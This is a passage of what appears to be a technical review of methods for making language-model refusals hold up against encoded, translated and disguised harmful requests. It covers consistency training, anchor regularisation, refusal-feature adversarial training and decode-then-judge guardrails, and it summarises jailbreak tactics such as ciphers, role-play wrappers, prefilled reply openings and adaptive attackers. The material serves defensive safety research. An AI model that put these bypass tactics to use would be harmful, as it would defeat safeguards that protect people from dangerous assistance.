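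where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which is 1 for 5 and 3. All the positions that either player can reach are multiples of 1/15. When the trainer shifts a query by 1/3 or 2/3, it never lands exactly on one of the evaluator's positions, and the closest it can get is 1/15 away.

If ε is below 1/15, shifted copies cover none of the evaluator's positions. The trainer has to receive all five queries one by one, and all five are misses. If ε is 0.08, which is just above 1/15, the trainer can finish after three misses:

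| Round | Evaluator's query | Already covered? | Positions the trainer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 1 | 1/5 | No | 1/5, 2/3 and 13/15 |
| 2 | 2/5 | No | 2/5 |
| 3 | 3/5 | Yes | None needed |

In round 1, the trainer copies both queries it has received, 0 and 1/5, and shifts the copies by 2/3. They land at 2/3 and 13/15, which are 1/15 away from positions 3/5 and 4/5 respectively. After the trainer adds 2/5 in the next round, all five positions are covered.

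The trainer in this example applies one shift per round to any number of stored queries. If it could add every shift of every query, it would cover the circle after two rounds. With ε above 2/15, a single query and its two shifted copies would be enough to cover it. If the trainer had the evaluator's own shifts of 1/5, it could reach every position exactly from one query and wouldn't need the training to generalise.

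Orbit averaging assumes that training draws on the whole group of transformations, whereas the game shows what can happen when the trainer and evaluator have different transformations. A developer who trains on single transformations is like the trainer with the wrong shifts. The transformed examples help with a held-out composition only if the effect of training on them generalizes to that composition.

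However, the game is designed so that training has only local effects, so it cannot show whether a model might learn a general rule instead. For example, a model that decoded any combination of transformations and judged the plain text would not have a fixed reach. The circle also has only five test positions, which the evaluator visits in a predictable order, while real requests can take an unlimited number of forms.

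If developers can train on a fixed benchmark's prompts, a high score may mean only that the model has learned to refuse those prompts. To test whether refusal holds for other forms of a request, an evaluator has to generate new forms after each round of training.

### Whether transformations act like group elements

The game treats transformations as members of a group. Wang and colleagues tested whether this approximately describes how transformations move a prompt's embedding. They used seven models and 13 single transformations, including requests for a particular answer format and a letter shift of 13. For each transformation T, they fitted

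T(x) ≈ αx + b

where x is the original embedding, α is a single number and b is a fixed shift. The fit was good, accounting on average for 81 to 90% of the variation in the transformed embeddings, depending on the model.

If transformation R comes first and L second, the formula predicts the effect of both:

L(R(x)) ≈ α_L(α_R x + b_R) + b_L = α_L α_R x + (α_L b_R + b_L)

The combined transformation should therefore have a scale of α_L α_R. In the two combinations tested, the fitted scale differed from this prediction by 0.3 to 6.4%. For one combination in Llama, the fitted scale was 0.785 and the prediction was 0.780. Reversing a transformation should also reverse its shift. Across six pairs of transformations and their inverses, the cosine similarity between one shift and the negative of the other was at least 0.887.

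These figures come from embeddings that average the activations of all the tokens after the model's first layer, and averaging alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose a transformation adds a 10-token instruction to a 30-token request. If the tokens hardly affect one another in the first layer, the new average is 0.75 times the request's average plus 0.25 times the instruction's. This has the form αx + b, whether or not the model represents the original and transformed requests as the same request. A second instruction would scale the average down again, as the formula for combinations predicts.

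The pattern was less reliable deeper in the models. In four of the seven models, the inverse test gave a negative similarity for at least one pair of transformations at the last token of the final layer. A letter shift of 13 restores the original text when applied twice, but in the models two applications only partly cancelled. The median score was 0.52, where 1 would mean exact cancellation and a random rotation would score about 0. Wang and colleagues call this result suggestive because they did not calibrate it against chance.

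A formula that predicted the embeddings of combined transformations in deeper layers could help developers decide which combinations to train on. The evidence so far covers only two combinations of formatting and wording changes, and none that include ciphers. It also doesn't show that a model would judge the transformed text correctly, because even a predictable shift in the embedding could move a harmful request to where the model doesn't refuse it.

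### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a model on every transformation alone and on some pairs, then reported results separately for the remaining pairs and for sequences of three. A small version of this experiment should need little compute, since Wang and colleagues' main fine-tuning runs each took only a few hours on a graphics processor, including evaluation.

With ten transformations there are 45 possible pairings, each in two orders, and 720 sequences of three. A developer could divide them as follows.

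| Forms | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text and single transformations | All 11 | The same 11, with new requests |
| 20 pairings | Both orders (40 forms) | The same 40, with new requests |
| 5 pairings | One order (5 forms) | The other order (5 forms) |
| 20 pairings | None | Both orders (40 forms) |
| Sequences of three | None | A sample of the 720 |

During training, each transformation can be paired with four others in both orders and with a fifth in one order only, leaving four more partners for testing. No group of transformations should be paired only with its own members, because Redhardt and colleagues found that isolated components made networks generalise worse. The five pairings trained in only one order should be ones where order changes the text, such as reversal with hexadecimal encoding.

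In both training and testing, every harmful request needs a harmless one on the same theme and in the same forms. If the prompt includes an introduction that names the encoding, the plain requests need it too, since Zhang and colleagues found that such an introduction alone could cause most of a model's loss of judgement. Sending the same test requests in every form also keeps differences in difficulty between requests from being mistaken for effects of the transformations.

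The decode check should cover every tested composition, before and after refusal training. Testing only before training would miss a model that had learned to refuse all decoding. The check should have the model write out harmless text and answer questions about its content in one word. Compositions that the model cannot decode belong in a separate group.

A useful comparison needs at least four versions of the model: one trained on plain text only, a second that adds single transformations, a third that also adds the selected pairs, and a fourth that adds all the pairs. All four should be trained on the same number of examples, with the same proportion of harmless ones. If, among the first three, only the third does well on the held-out pairs, training on combinations made the difference. The fourth shows how well the model can do when no pair is new, and so how much of any shortfall comes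 from novelty.

The starting model should have public post-training data, so researchers can check whether its earlier refusal training included the held-out compositions. Tülu 3 is a candidate, but its ordinary post-training had already improved its judgement of one encoding. The experiment would therefore need to measure the model's harm gap on every form at the start.

Different kinds of learning would give different results:

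| What the model learned | Forms in training | Held-out pairs | Sequences of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate rule for each form | Refuses harmful only | Answers both | Answers both |
| To refuse unfamiliar forms | Refuses harmful only | Refuses both | Refuses both |
| To judge text after up to two changes | Refuses harmful only | Refuses harmful only | Does not separate them |
| To judge the meaning at any tested depth | Refuses harmful only | Refuses harmful only | Refuses harmful only |

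With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chance could move the measured harm gap for one composition by up to about 0.14 in either direction. An average over the 40 entirely new pairs would be more precise. Because some of the many pairs measured could score badly by chance, researchers could also retest the worst ones with new requests to see whether the failures were real.

They should also measure each test prompt's distance from the nearest training prompt. If refusal of harmful requests on held-out pairs falls with distance, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the training probably worked mainly on prompts close to the training examples. If the harm gap stays large even for distant prompts that the model can decode, the model has more likely learned to judge requests by their meaning.

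## Training the model to respond alike to both forms of a request

Refusal training on transformed requests needs a suitable reply for every training prompt. *Consistency training* uses the model's own response to the plain request as the target for the altered one. The model is trained to refuse an altered request if it refuses the plain version, and otherwise to give the same answer it gives to the plain version, such as an explanation of how to bake bread.

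Consistency training doesn't require developers to write replies or label requests as harmful, so covering many forms takes little work. The model's reply to a plain request could serve as the target for all 820 sequences of one to three transformations from a list of ten. That reply also reflects the model's current abilities and rules, whereas a fixed dataset can preserve an older model's weaker answers or a policy the developer has since dropped. But if the model wrongly answers a harmful request in plain text, consistency training teaches it to answer the altered versions too.

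### What training tries to match

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two objectives in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In the formulas below, x is the plain prompt and x̃ is the altered one.

The first objective matches outputs. James Chua and others introduced it in 2024 to make models less swayed by irrelevant cues, such as a user's mistaken opinion. The starting model writes a reply y to x, and training then makes y more probable as a reply to x̃ by minimising

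L(output) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is token number t of the reply. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and only the source of the reply is new.

The second objective, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches activations while the model reads the prompt:

L(activation) = average over layers l and positions t of ‖hₗₜ(x̃) − h⁰ₗₜ(x)‖²

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained and h⁰ for the fixed activations of the starting model. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences between two lists of numbers, so activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1) contribute 4. Training needs no replies because the loss is computed only on the prompt.

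A preliminary experiment suggested that this could work. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, Gemma 2 2B resisted 49% of the time. This rose to 86% when Irpan and colleagues replaced its activations on the prompt with those from the question alone. Replacing activations at a single layer raised it to only 65%, so they trained on all layers. Training on all positions made the model behave erratically, so they compared activations only on the run of identical tokens at the end of the two prompts.

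Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed which replies the model learns from. In their method, the model in training (the student) writes its own reply to the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model (the teacher) reads the plain prompt and rates each token of the student's reply. The training signal for token t is

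δₜ = log p(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p⁰(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability and p⁰ the teacher's. Averaged over the student's own replies, this is the per-token *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. It is zero when they agree.

Suppose a reply can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The student assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 given the altered prompt, while the teacher assigns 0.05 and 0.95 given the plain one. With natural logarithms, δ is 2.77 for "Sure" and −1.56 for "Sorry", so its average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56, or about 1.91. Training lowers this average by making the student less likely to begin with "Sure".

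The method is *on-policy*, meaning that the current model writes the replies used in training. Output matching is offline, because the model writes all the target replies before training starts. Offline training gives the model practice at continuing a refusal that is already under way, while on-policy training also corrects the harmful replies the model would have begun.

### Safety gained and helpfulness lost

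Irpan and colleagues tested both their objectives on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. They altered harmful requests through role-play, added text, and long lists of harmless requests that hid the harmful one. For training, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

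The table gives the results for Gemini. The first two columns show the share of disguised harmful requests from two collections that drew a harmful answer. The last two show the share of harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless requests from XSTest are plainly worded but sound harmful, while those from WildJailbreak are written in the same style as disguised harmful requests.

| Training | ClearHarm, harmful answered | WildguardTest, harmful answered | XSTest, harmless answered | WildJailbreak, harmless answered |
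|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

With output matching, 5.7% of attacks succeeded and the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests, averaged over the two tests of each kind. With activation matching, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%. Using both objectives together gave almost the same result as output matching alone. The DPO version trained the model to prefer its reply to the plain prompt over its reply to the altered one.

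Output matching caused Gemini to refuse about a quarter more of the disguised harmless requests. Much of this increase probably came from the choice of training pairs, whose targets were all refusals. Training on harmful prompts alone had a similar effect in *WildTeaming at Scale*. An easy remedy in consistency training is to use the model's own answers to plain harmless requests as targets for the disguised versions. Irpan and colleagues expected that adding suitable data would reduce the refusals, but they left it out to compare the methods in isolation. They also note that some training settings reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less too.

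These figures give a rough estimate of the harm gap on disguised requests, calculated as the share of attacks that failed minus the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that went unanswered. With the WildguardTest attacks, the gap is 0.51 before training, 0.65 after output matching and 0.71 after activation matching. With the ClearHarm attacks, it is 0.30, 0.70 and 0.43, so neither method is clearly better. Training on replies from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 0.74 on WildguardTest and 0.76 on ClearHarm, higher than either method. Taking the targets from the model itself therefore brought no visible benefit for refusal on this model. The estimate is loose because the harmful and harmless requests don't match in theme, and because having only 105 harmless WildJailbreak prompts leaves a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

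Results also varied between models. On Gemma 3 27B, output matching reduced successful ClearHarm attacks from 76.4% to 11.0%, and the model still answered 89.4% of the disguised harmless requests. On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, a third of the attacks still worked. Activation matching reduced the success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% on Gemma 2 27B, but only from 76.4% to 56.3% on Gemma 3 27B. The results combine disguises used in training with new ones, so they can't show how well either method generalises to new disguises.

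### Learning from the model's own attempts

Han and colleagues trained three models with the on-policy and offline methods, using 100 harmful requests and a disguised version of each. They then ran two tests on 100 other requests. The fixed test used disguises written in advance. In the adaptive test, another language model practised on 15 of the requests to learn how to defeat each trained model. It then had eight sessions of up to five attempts at each of 83 others, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt worked.

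Three further tests measured whether the models kept their abilities: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

| Model | Training | Fixed attacks succeeding | Adaptive attacks succeeding | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Offline | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
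| Qwen3-4B | On-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Offline | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | On-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Offline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | On-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

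The paper's figures for the average success rate of adaptive attacks against the offline method are inconsistent. The abstract implies 13%, the results section gives 5%, and the per-model values in the table average about 10%.

Offline and on-policy training had nearly the same results against fixed attacks. On both Qwen models, adaptive attacks succeeded on 10 to 14 of the 83 requests after offline training, but on none or one after on-policy training. On gpt-oss-20b, offline training also stopped every adaptive attack, but the model could no longer do mathematics or follow instructions. A model that gives hardly any useful replies will give few harmful ones, so this result isn't evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

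The on-policy method also lowered some benchmark scores. Qwen3-8B lost 19 percentage points on GPQA and 22 on MATH-500, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on IFEval. Some of these losses may have come from the models refusing harmless questions. The attack experiments included no harmless requests disguised in the same ways, so they can't be used to calculate a harm gap.

Part of the advantage may come from the training settings. For all three models, Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for the offline method, which makes each update larger and can do more damage. Offline training did much less harm in experiments by Irpan and colleagues. Gemma 3 4B scored 65.9% on a general knowledge test both before and after output matching against disguised requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 90.3% to 85.4%. A comparison that tuned the learning rate for each method would show how much the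 source of the replies matters.

The adaptive test is still stronger evidence of generalization than a fixed list of prompts, because the attacker could invent framings that the model had never seen. However, all the training disguises were role-play or invented scenarios, and the attacker learned from examples of the same kind. The models may have learned to recognize a disguised request in a story without learning anything about other changes of form.

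### Which part of the model to match

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, introduced objectives that match each of these parts and compared them with matching outputs and matching a layer's overall activations. They write all such methods in one form:

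L = average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of the input x, f is whatever the developer wants to keep the same, and d measures the difference.

Their results conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues. Averaged over five models, ClearHarm attacks succeeded 35% of the time before training, 36% after output matching and 27% after attention matching. Both papers tested Gemma 3 4B. In the earlier paper, output matching cut the success rate of attacks on it from 88.8% to 33.7%. In the later one, the rate rose from 51% to 61%, a difference that could be chance with 100 test prompts.

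One likely reason is the amount of training. After filtering, Gautam and colleagues had between 65 and 175 plain requests per model, each with up to four disguised versions, and trained a small set of added parameters for 500 steps. Irpan and colleagues had more examples in most cases and chose the best of several learning rates for each model. The two studies also used different attacks. Output matching can evidently fail when developers apply it with little training or to the wrong examples.

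Results for attention matching also varied widely around the average. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by about half on the two Gemma models, from 51% to 23% and from 49% to 24%. On Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything, it rose from 6% to 27%. Because the method can make a safe model less safe, it needs testing on each model separately. It is unclear whether Gautam and colleagues tested matching overall activations against these attacks, because one table lists figures for it but, according to the caption of another, they did not run that test.

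Both papers found that matching outputs and matching activations change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to resist users' mistaken suggestions, output matching made the model's replies to the two prompts more alike but its activations less alike. Gautam and colleagues compared the average change in activations that each method caused on the same task. The three methods that match internal states moved the activations in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.79 in a middle layer. Output matching moved them in a direction nearly at right angles to those.

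A model can learn to give the same reply to two forms of a request without representing them in the same way. Similar replies on the training forms therefore don't show whether training has linked refusal to each form separately or to a shared representation of harm, which could help the model refuse requests changed by combinations of transformations held out of training.

### Why the plain version should stay fixed

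All of these methods use the plain version as a fixed target and move the altered version towards it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* that a penalty treating both versions equally can have a bad side effect.

Let Rₐ be the model's average error on one version of a task and Rₒ its average error on another. A symmetric penalty adds the variance of the two errors to their mean:

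L = ½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4)(Rₐ − Rₒ)²

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for a difference between Rₐ and Rₒ. Suppose Rₐ is 0.1, Rₒ is 0.5 and λ is 5. The mean is 0.3 and the penalty is 1.25 × 0.16 = 0.2, so L is 0.5. If the model gets worse at the first version and Rₐ rises to 0.3, the mean rises to 0.4 but the penalty falls to 0.05. L then drops to 0.45, even though the model is worse at one version and no better at the other.

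Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever λ is greater than 1 divided by the difference between the errors, which is 2.5 here, as long as training can change one error without changing the other. The example shows that a term for correctness, like the one Wu and colleagues added to their variance penalty, may not be enough if the inconsistency penalty is too strong.

The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), chooses one version as an anchor and replaces the penalty with

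(Rₒ − sg[Rₐ])²

The symbol sg means "stop gradient", an instruction to treat Rₐ as a constant when calculating how to change the model. The penalty can then directly change only Rₒ. Wang and colleagues point out that the anchor can still get worse, because both versions use the same weights.

The anchors are multiple-choice or true-or-false versions of a task, which a program can grade. The other versions ask for free-form replies, including replies to disguised harmful requests, and a language model has to judge those. If the free-form replies score better than the anchor, AIR lowers their scores, on the assumption that the model being trained has learned to please the judge. This is useful when the assumption holds, but it would also penalize a model that was actually better at free-form replies.

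The team trained Qwen2.5-14B with reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety, moral and mathematical tasks. The table shows the safety results. A group contains all the versions of one task, and the model gets credit for a group only if every reply is correct. The new prompts came from different language models and a different procedure than the training prompts.

| Penalty | Familiar kind, prompts correct | Familiar kind, whole groups correct | New prompts, prompts correct | New prompts, whole groups correct |
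|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| Symmetric | 82.2% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| AIR | 98.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 60.8% |

The symmetric penalty made the model worse on every measure, as the theory predicts. It did less damage in mathematics, where a program can check most versions and no version is much less reliable than the others. AIR most improved how often the model succeeded on every version in a group of new prompts, though it still failed on at least one version in about four groups out of ten. The safety tasks come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the model would answer harmless requests in the same disguises.

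AIR compares average scores rather than individual replies, so it is more flexible than output matching. A refusal in Korean and one in English can both score as correct even if they share no words.

### Training against changes in activations

Adversarial training on activations, unlike the methods above, does not need examples of altered requests. It changes the model's activations directly and trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite the change. If a transformation works by shifting activations in some direction, training against that shift could protect against the transformation even if no developer had thought of it.

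Latent adversarial training searches for the most damaging change. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write the general objective as

max over θ of the average of [ min over δ of z(H + δ) ]

H stands for the model's activations on a harmful request, and δ is a change to them, usually with a limit on its size. The score z measures how strongly the model favors a refusal over a harmful answer. The inner step finds the δ that lowers z the most, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ to raise z again. Searching for δ during training takes a lot of compute.

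Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, replaces the search with a single change that is easy to calculate. It uses the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which they call the refusal feature. During training, ReFAT sets each harmful request's position along this direction to the average for harmless requests:

h′ = h − (part of h along the direction) + (average part for harmless requests)

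Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the first coordinate averages 1 for harmless requests. ReFAT then moves a harmful request from (3, 1) to (1, 1). The model has to refuse it anyway, so it must learn to recognise harm from the rest of its activations. ReFAT recalculates the direction during training.

Yu and colleagues chose this change because several attacks appear to cause it. They applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. In all three models, each kind of attack moved activations partly in the direction opposite to the refusal feature. When they restored the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working. They report that ReFAT made the three models considerably more robust to a range of attacks and required much less computation than earlier adversarial training.

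They also argue that removing the refusal feature is close to the worst possible change, based on a comparison with 99 random changes per request. This is a weak test because activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random change will usually have little effect on any particular behaviour. A change can have a larger effect than all 99 and still be far from the worst.

Yu and colleagues described the loss of the refusal feature as a mechanism that attacks share, whereas Kirch and colleagues concluded that different alterations exploit different features of a prompt. Both could be right if the different alterations all eventually lead to the loss of the refusal feature. But Chua and colleagues found that some reworded requests activated the refusal signal and still drew harmful answers, which the shared mechanism doesn't explain.

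### Whether these methods suit encoded requests

Activation matching is poorly suited to ciphers because it compares activations only on the identical tokens at the end of the two prompts. For example, shifting each letter of "How do people bake bread?" by one place gives "Ipx ep qfpqmf cblf csfbe?" The two versions share almost nothing except the question mark and the markers that end the user's turn, so the loss excludes nearly the whole request. A role-play wrapper that keeps the original request intact at the end of the prompt leaves many more tokens to compare.

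Gautam and colleagues found that such methods fail in two related situations. In the first, someone has already written the opening of the model's reply. The model processes text from left to right, so this opening can't affect its activations on the prompt. Those activations are identical with and without the opening, so training has nothing to correct. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding the opening raised the rate of harmful answers by 52 percentage points before training, 50 after activation matching, and zero after output matching.

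The second situation is a long conversation in which the user keeps rejecting the model's answers until its replies sound distressed. The plain version is only the original question, so most of the conversation has no counterpart to match. Before this training, Gemma 3 27B gave highly distressed replies 62% of the time after 20 turns on one set of tasks. Each of the three methods that match internal states raised this to between 85% and 90%, while output matching reduced it to zero. An encoded request also lacks counterparts in its plain version, but the comparison is only suggestive because the request changes the notation and doesn't add a long history.

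The few shared tokens at the end of an encoded prompt might still be useful, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations there reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Training could push those activations towards their values for the plain request, but the model can reliably match those values on new requests only if it has decoded the text by that point.

Output matching doesn't require the two forms of a request to share tokens, so developers can apply it to any encoding. However, the target is difficult to choose. If a request is translated from English into Korean, matching the English reply exactly would teach the model to answer Korean speakers in English. Developers would need to either translate the target or match only whether the model refuses.

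If a model can decode a cipher only by writing out the hidden text, the reply to the plain request is a poor training target because it contains no decoding step. On-policy training could even discourage decoding. The teacher sees only the plain prompt, so it would assign a low probability to a reply that begins with the decoded text, and training would make the student less likely to begin that way. Replies to harmless encoded requests would worsen most, because the model must decode a request to answer it correctly but not to refuse it.

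ReFAT and latent adversarial training avoid the problem of targets for encoded text, but they too depend on what the activations contain. ReFAT teaches a model to find other traces of harm when the main one is missing, but there may be none if the model hasn't decoded the request. An encoding could also change activations by far more than the size limit on δ, and robustness to small changes may not necessarily extend that far. *The Evaluation Game* found a similar limit in ordinary refusal training, where models refused less often the further prompts were from the training examples.

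None of these teams reported results for encodings. Irpan and colleagues name only natural-language disguises, and Han and colleagues say they left out cipher-style attacks. Gautam and colleagues used disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, and Wang and colleagues used common templates alongside their multiple-choice anchors. Yu and colleagues analysed four kinds of attack: optimised suffixes, rewriting by another model, a genetic search and handwritten templates. Some of the disguises may combine several tactics, but no team kept particular combinations out of training and scored them separately.

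The experiment on held-out pairs proposed for refusal training could easily test consistency training too. One model could train on its own replies to the plain requests, harmful and harmless, and a second on standard refusals and answers to the same prompts. If the first model did better on held-out pairs, that would be evidence that matching its own behaviour helps a model generalise. The comparison should begin with forms that the model can decode without writing out the decoded request, because it can learn to answer those as it answers the plain request.

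## Decoding a request before judging it

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to an altered request as it would to the plain one. A system can instead recover the plain request and judge that, which is called canonicalisation. The judge needs no refusal training on transformed text because it receives only ordinary prose, but refusal then depends on how reliably the system decodes requests.

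### Undoing the steps in order

Let f be the judge's decision on plain text, and let c be a procedure that turns any version of a request into plain text. If c always recovers the plain text p, then

f(c(τ₂(τ₁(p)))) = f(p)

for any two transformations and any judge. The procedure doesn't need any practice with that particular combination, because it can undo τ₂ and then undo τ₁. Ten decoding steps are therefore enough for all 820 sequences of up to three transformations, and for longer sequences too. The judge's own mistakes remain. If it would let a harmful request through in plain text, it will let it through in every form.

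The hard part of decoding is working out which steps to undo and when to stop. For example, moving each letter of "keep soup cold" three places forward gives "nhhs vrxs frog", and reversing the whole text gives "gorf sxrv shhn". A decoder has to reverse the text again, recognize that it hasn't finished, and move each letter back three places. A decoder that looked only at "frog" would stop too early because "frog" is a word, but "nhhs" and "vrxs" show that a step remains.

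Some decoding mistakes do more harm than others. If the decoder reverses each word separately instead of the whole text, it gets "cold soup keep" instead of "keep soup cold", which still conveys the gist. If it moves the letters back two places instead of three, it gets "lffq tpvq dpme", which is obviously wrong, so it can try again. A mistake in a single letter can be worse. Moving the "f" of "frog" back four places gives "keep soup bold", which is made of English words but is a different request.

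For a reversible cipher, a simple program can catch that slip by encoding the decoded text again and comparing the result with the received text. "Keep soup bold" becomes "gore sxrv shhn", which differs from the received text by one letter. This check confirms that the decoder carried out its chosen steps correctly, but not that it chose the right steps. It also doesn't work for translation or rewording, where the same request has many acceptable versions.

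A rough calculation shows how much decoding errors could shrink the harm gap. Suppose the system decodes a share q of requests correctly, and a misread request gives no information about whether the original was harmful. The gap on transformed text is then q times the gap on plain text. If decoding takes two steps, each independently correct 95% of the time, q is about 0.90, and a gap of 0.90 on plain text falls to 0.81 on transformed text.

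If the judge refuses 95% of harmful plain requests and 5% of harmless ones, and treats misread text like harmless text, it refuses about 86% of harmful transformed requests and 5% of harmless ones. If the system instead refuses everything it fails to decode, those rates are about 95% and 14%. The gap between the two rates is 81 percentage points either way, so refusing unreadable text stops more harmful requests but also wrongly refuses more harmless ones.

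### Rewriting the input

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) defines the goal using equivalence classes, which group inputs with the same meaning. A "link" M pairs each input in one set with an input in another, such as an English instruction with its Welsh translation. The two inputs must have the same core meaning and be either both harmful or both harmless. A system is M-link safe if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to its partner.

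As with invariance, safety on links that start from plain text isn't enough for combined transformations. The system must also be safe on links that start from already transformed text. A system that refuses everything would meet the definition, so Broomfield and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests.

Their defence, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, has a language model rewrite each input as a plain English instruction without answering it. The protected model then responds to the rewritten version. If it refuses, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise the protected model answers the original input.

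They tested this on GPT-4o with requests that appeared as text spread over several images. In half of the test conditions, the images also defined a word code, so the rewriting model had to read the images and undo the code. This is a small test of converting a request changed by combined transformations into a standard form, though the results average over both kinds of condition. The comparison system, NeMo Guardrails, is a widely used Nvidia toolkit in which a language model moderates the conversation.

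| System | Harmful requests that got through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-4o with NeMo Guardrails | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o with the rewriting guardrail | 6% | 17% |
| The guardrail's check by itself | 14% | 6% |

The two guardrails stopped almost the same share of harmful requests and differed clearly only on harmless ones. The figures are also consistent with the rewriting check and GPT-4o making independent errors. The check misses 14% of harmful requests, and if GPT-4o answers 44% of those, about 6% of all harmful requests get through. The same reasoning predicts that about 18% of harmless requests would be refused, close to the 17% observed.

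The test had only 90 distinct harmless instructions, so the rise from 13% to 17% could be chance. Broomfield and colleagues based those instructions on common uses of language models rather than on the themes of the harmful ones, so the two sets are easier to tell apart than matched pairs would be. They also didn't run the guardrail on the text ciphers they studied elsewhere in the paper.

When the protected model doesn't refuse the rewritten text, it responds to the original request. This matters for longer compositions, because the rewriting step may misread a harmful request as harmless while the protected model decodes the original correctly. Only the model's ordinary refusal training would then prevent it from answering. Having the model answer the rewritten text instead would remove this risk, since it would respond to the misreading, but users with harmless requests would get wrong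 answers whenever the rewriting went wrong.

For translated requests, English is the obvious standard form. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that translation and extra processing in English helped smaller models and languages with little training text, but helped Llama-70B little. This suggests that the larger model already did much of the conversion to English internally.

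*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason why weaker languages benefit. Prompts in the languages it studied connected only weakly to the model's representation of harm in English, although this evidence is correlational. It also found that English-centred safety training captures culturally specific expressions of harm poorly. A literal translation into fluent English might therefore still fail to convey to the judge what the request means to the person who wrote it.

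### Decoding inside the model's reasoning

The model doesn't need a separate rewriting step if it can write out the decoded request before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to do this and then consult a written policy.

OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training request, it put the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt and had the model reason about the request and reply. A grader with access to the policy filtered the results. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and replies, so the model learned to recall the policy by itself. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, again using a grader that could consult the policy. People did not need to write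 or label any replies.

The published example is a request for help in avoiding the police, with every letter shifted by 13 places. o1 writes out the decoded sentence in its reasoning, compares it with the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. The model canonicalises the request before judging it, and the user never sees the decoded text. This is an easy case because models have had more training on a shift of 13 than on any other.

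OpenAI left encoded and non-English examples out of the safety training and then checked whether refusal carried over to them. This is the test most directly relevant to transformations, and OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety scenarios outside the training data. The result supports the idea behind the method, which is that the policy applies to the decoded request, so safety training may not need to include a cipher the model has learned to read elsewhere. However, it doesn't show whether a model would decode and refuse a request that had been translated and then encoded.

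Written reasoning may help with such combinations. Written steps helped the small transformers that Ramesh and colleagues trained, but only when the training data included some combinations. Including some harmless and harmful combinations in safety training, with the decoding written out, would therefore be a safer choice than training on single encodings.

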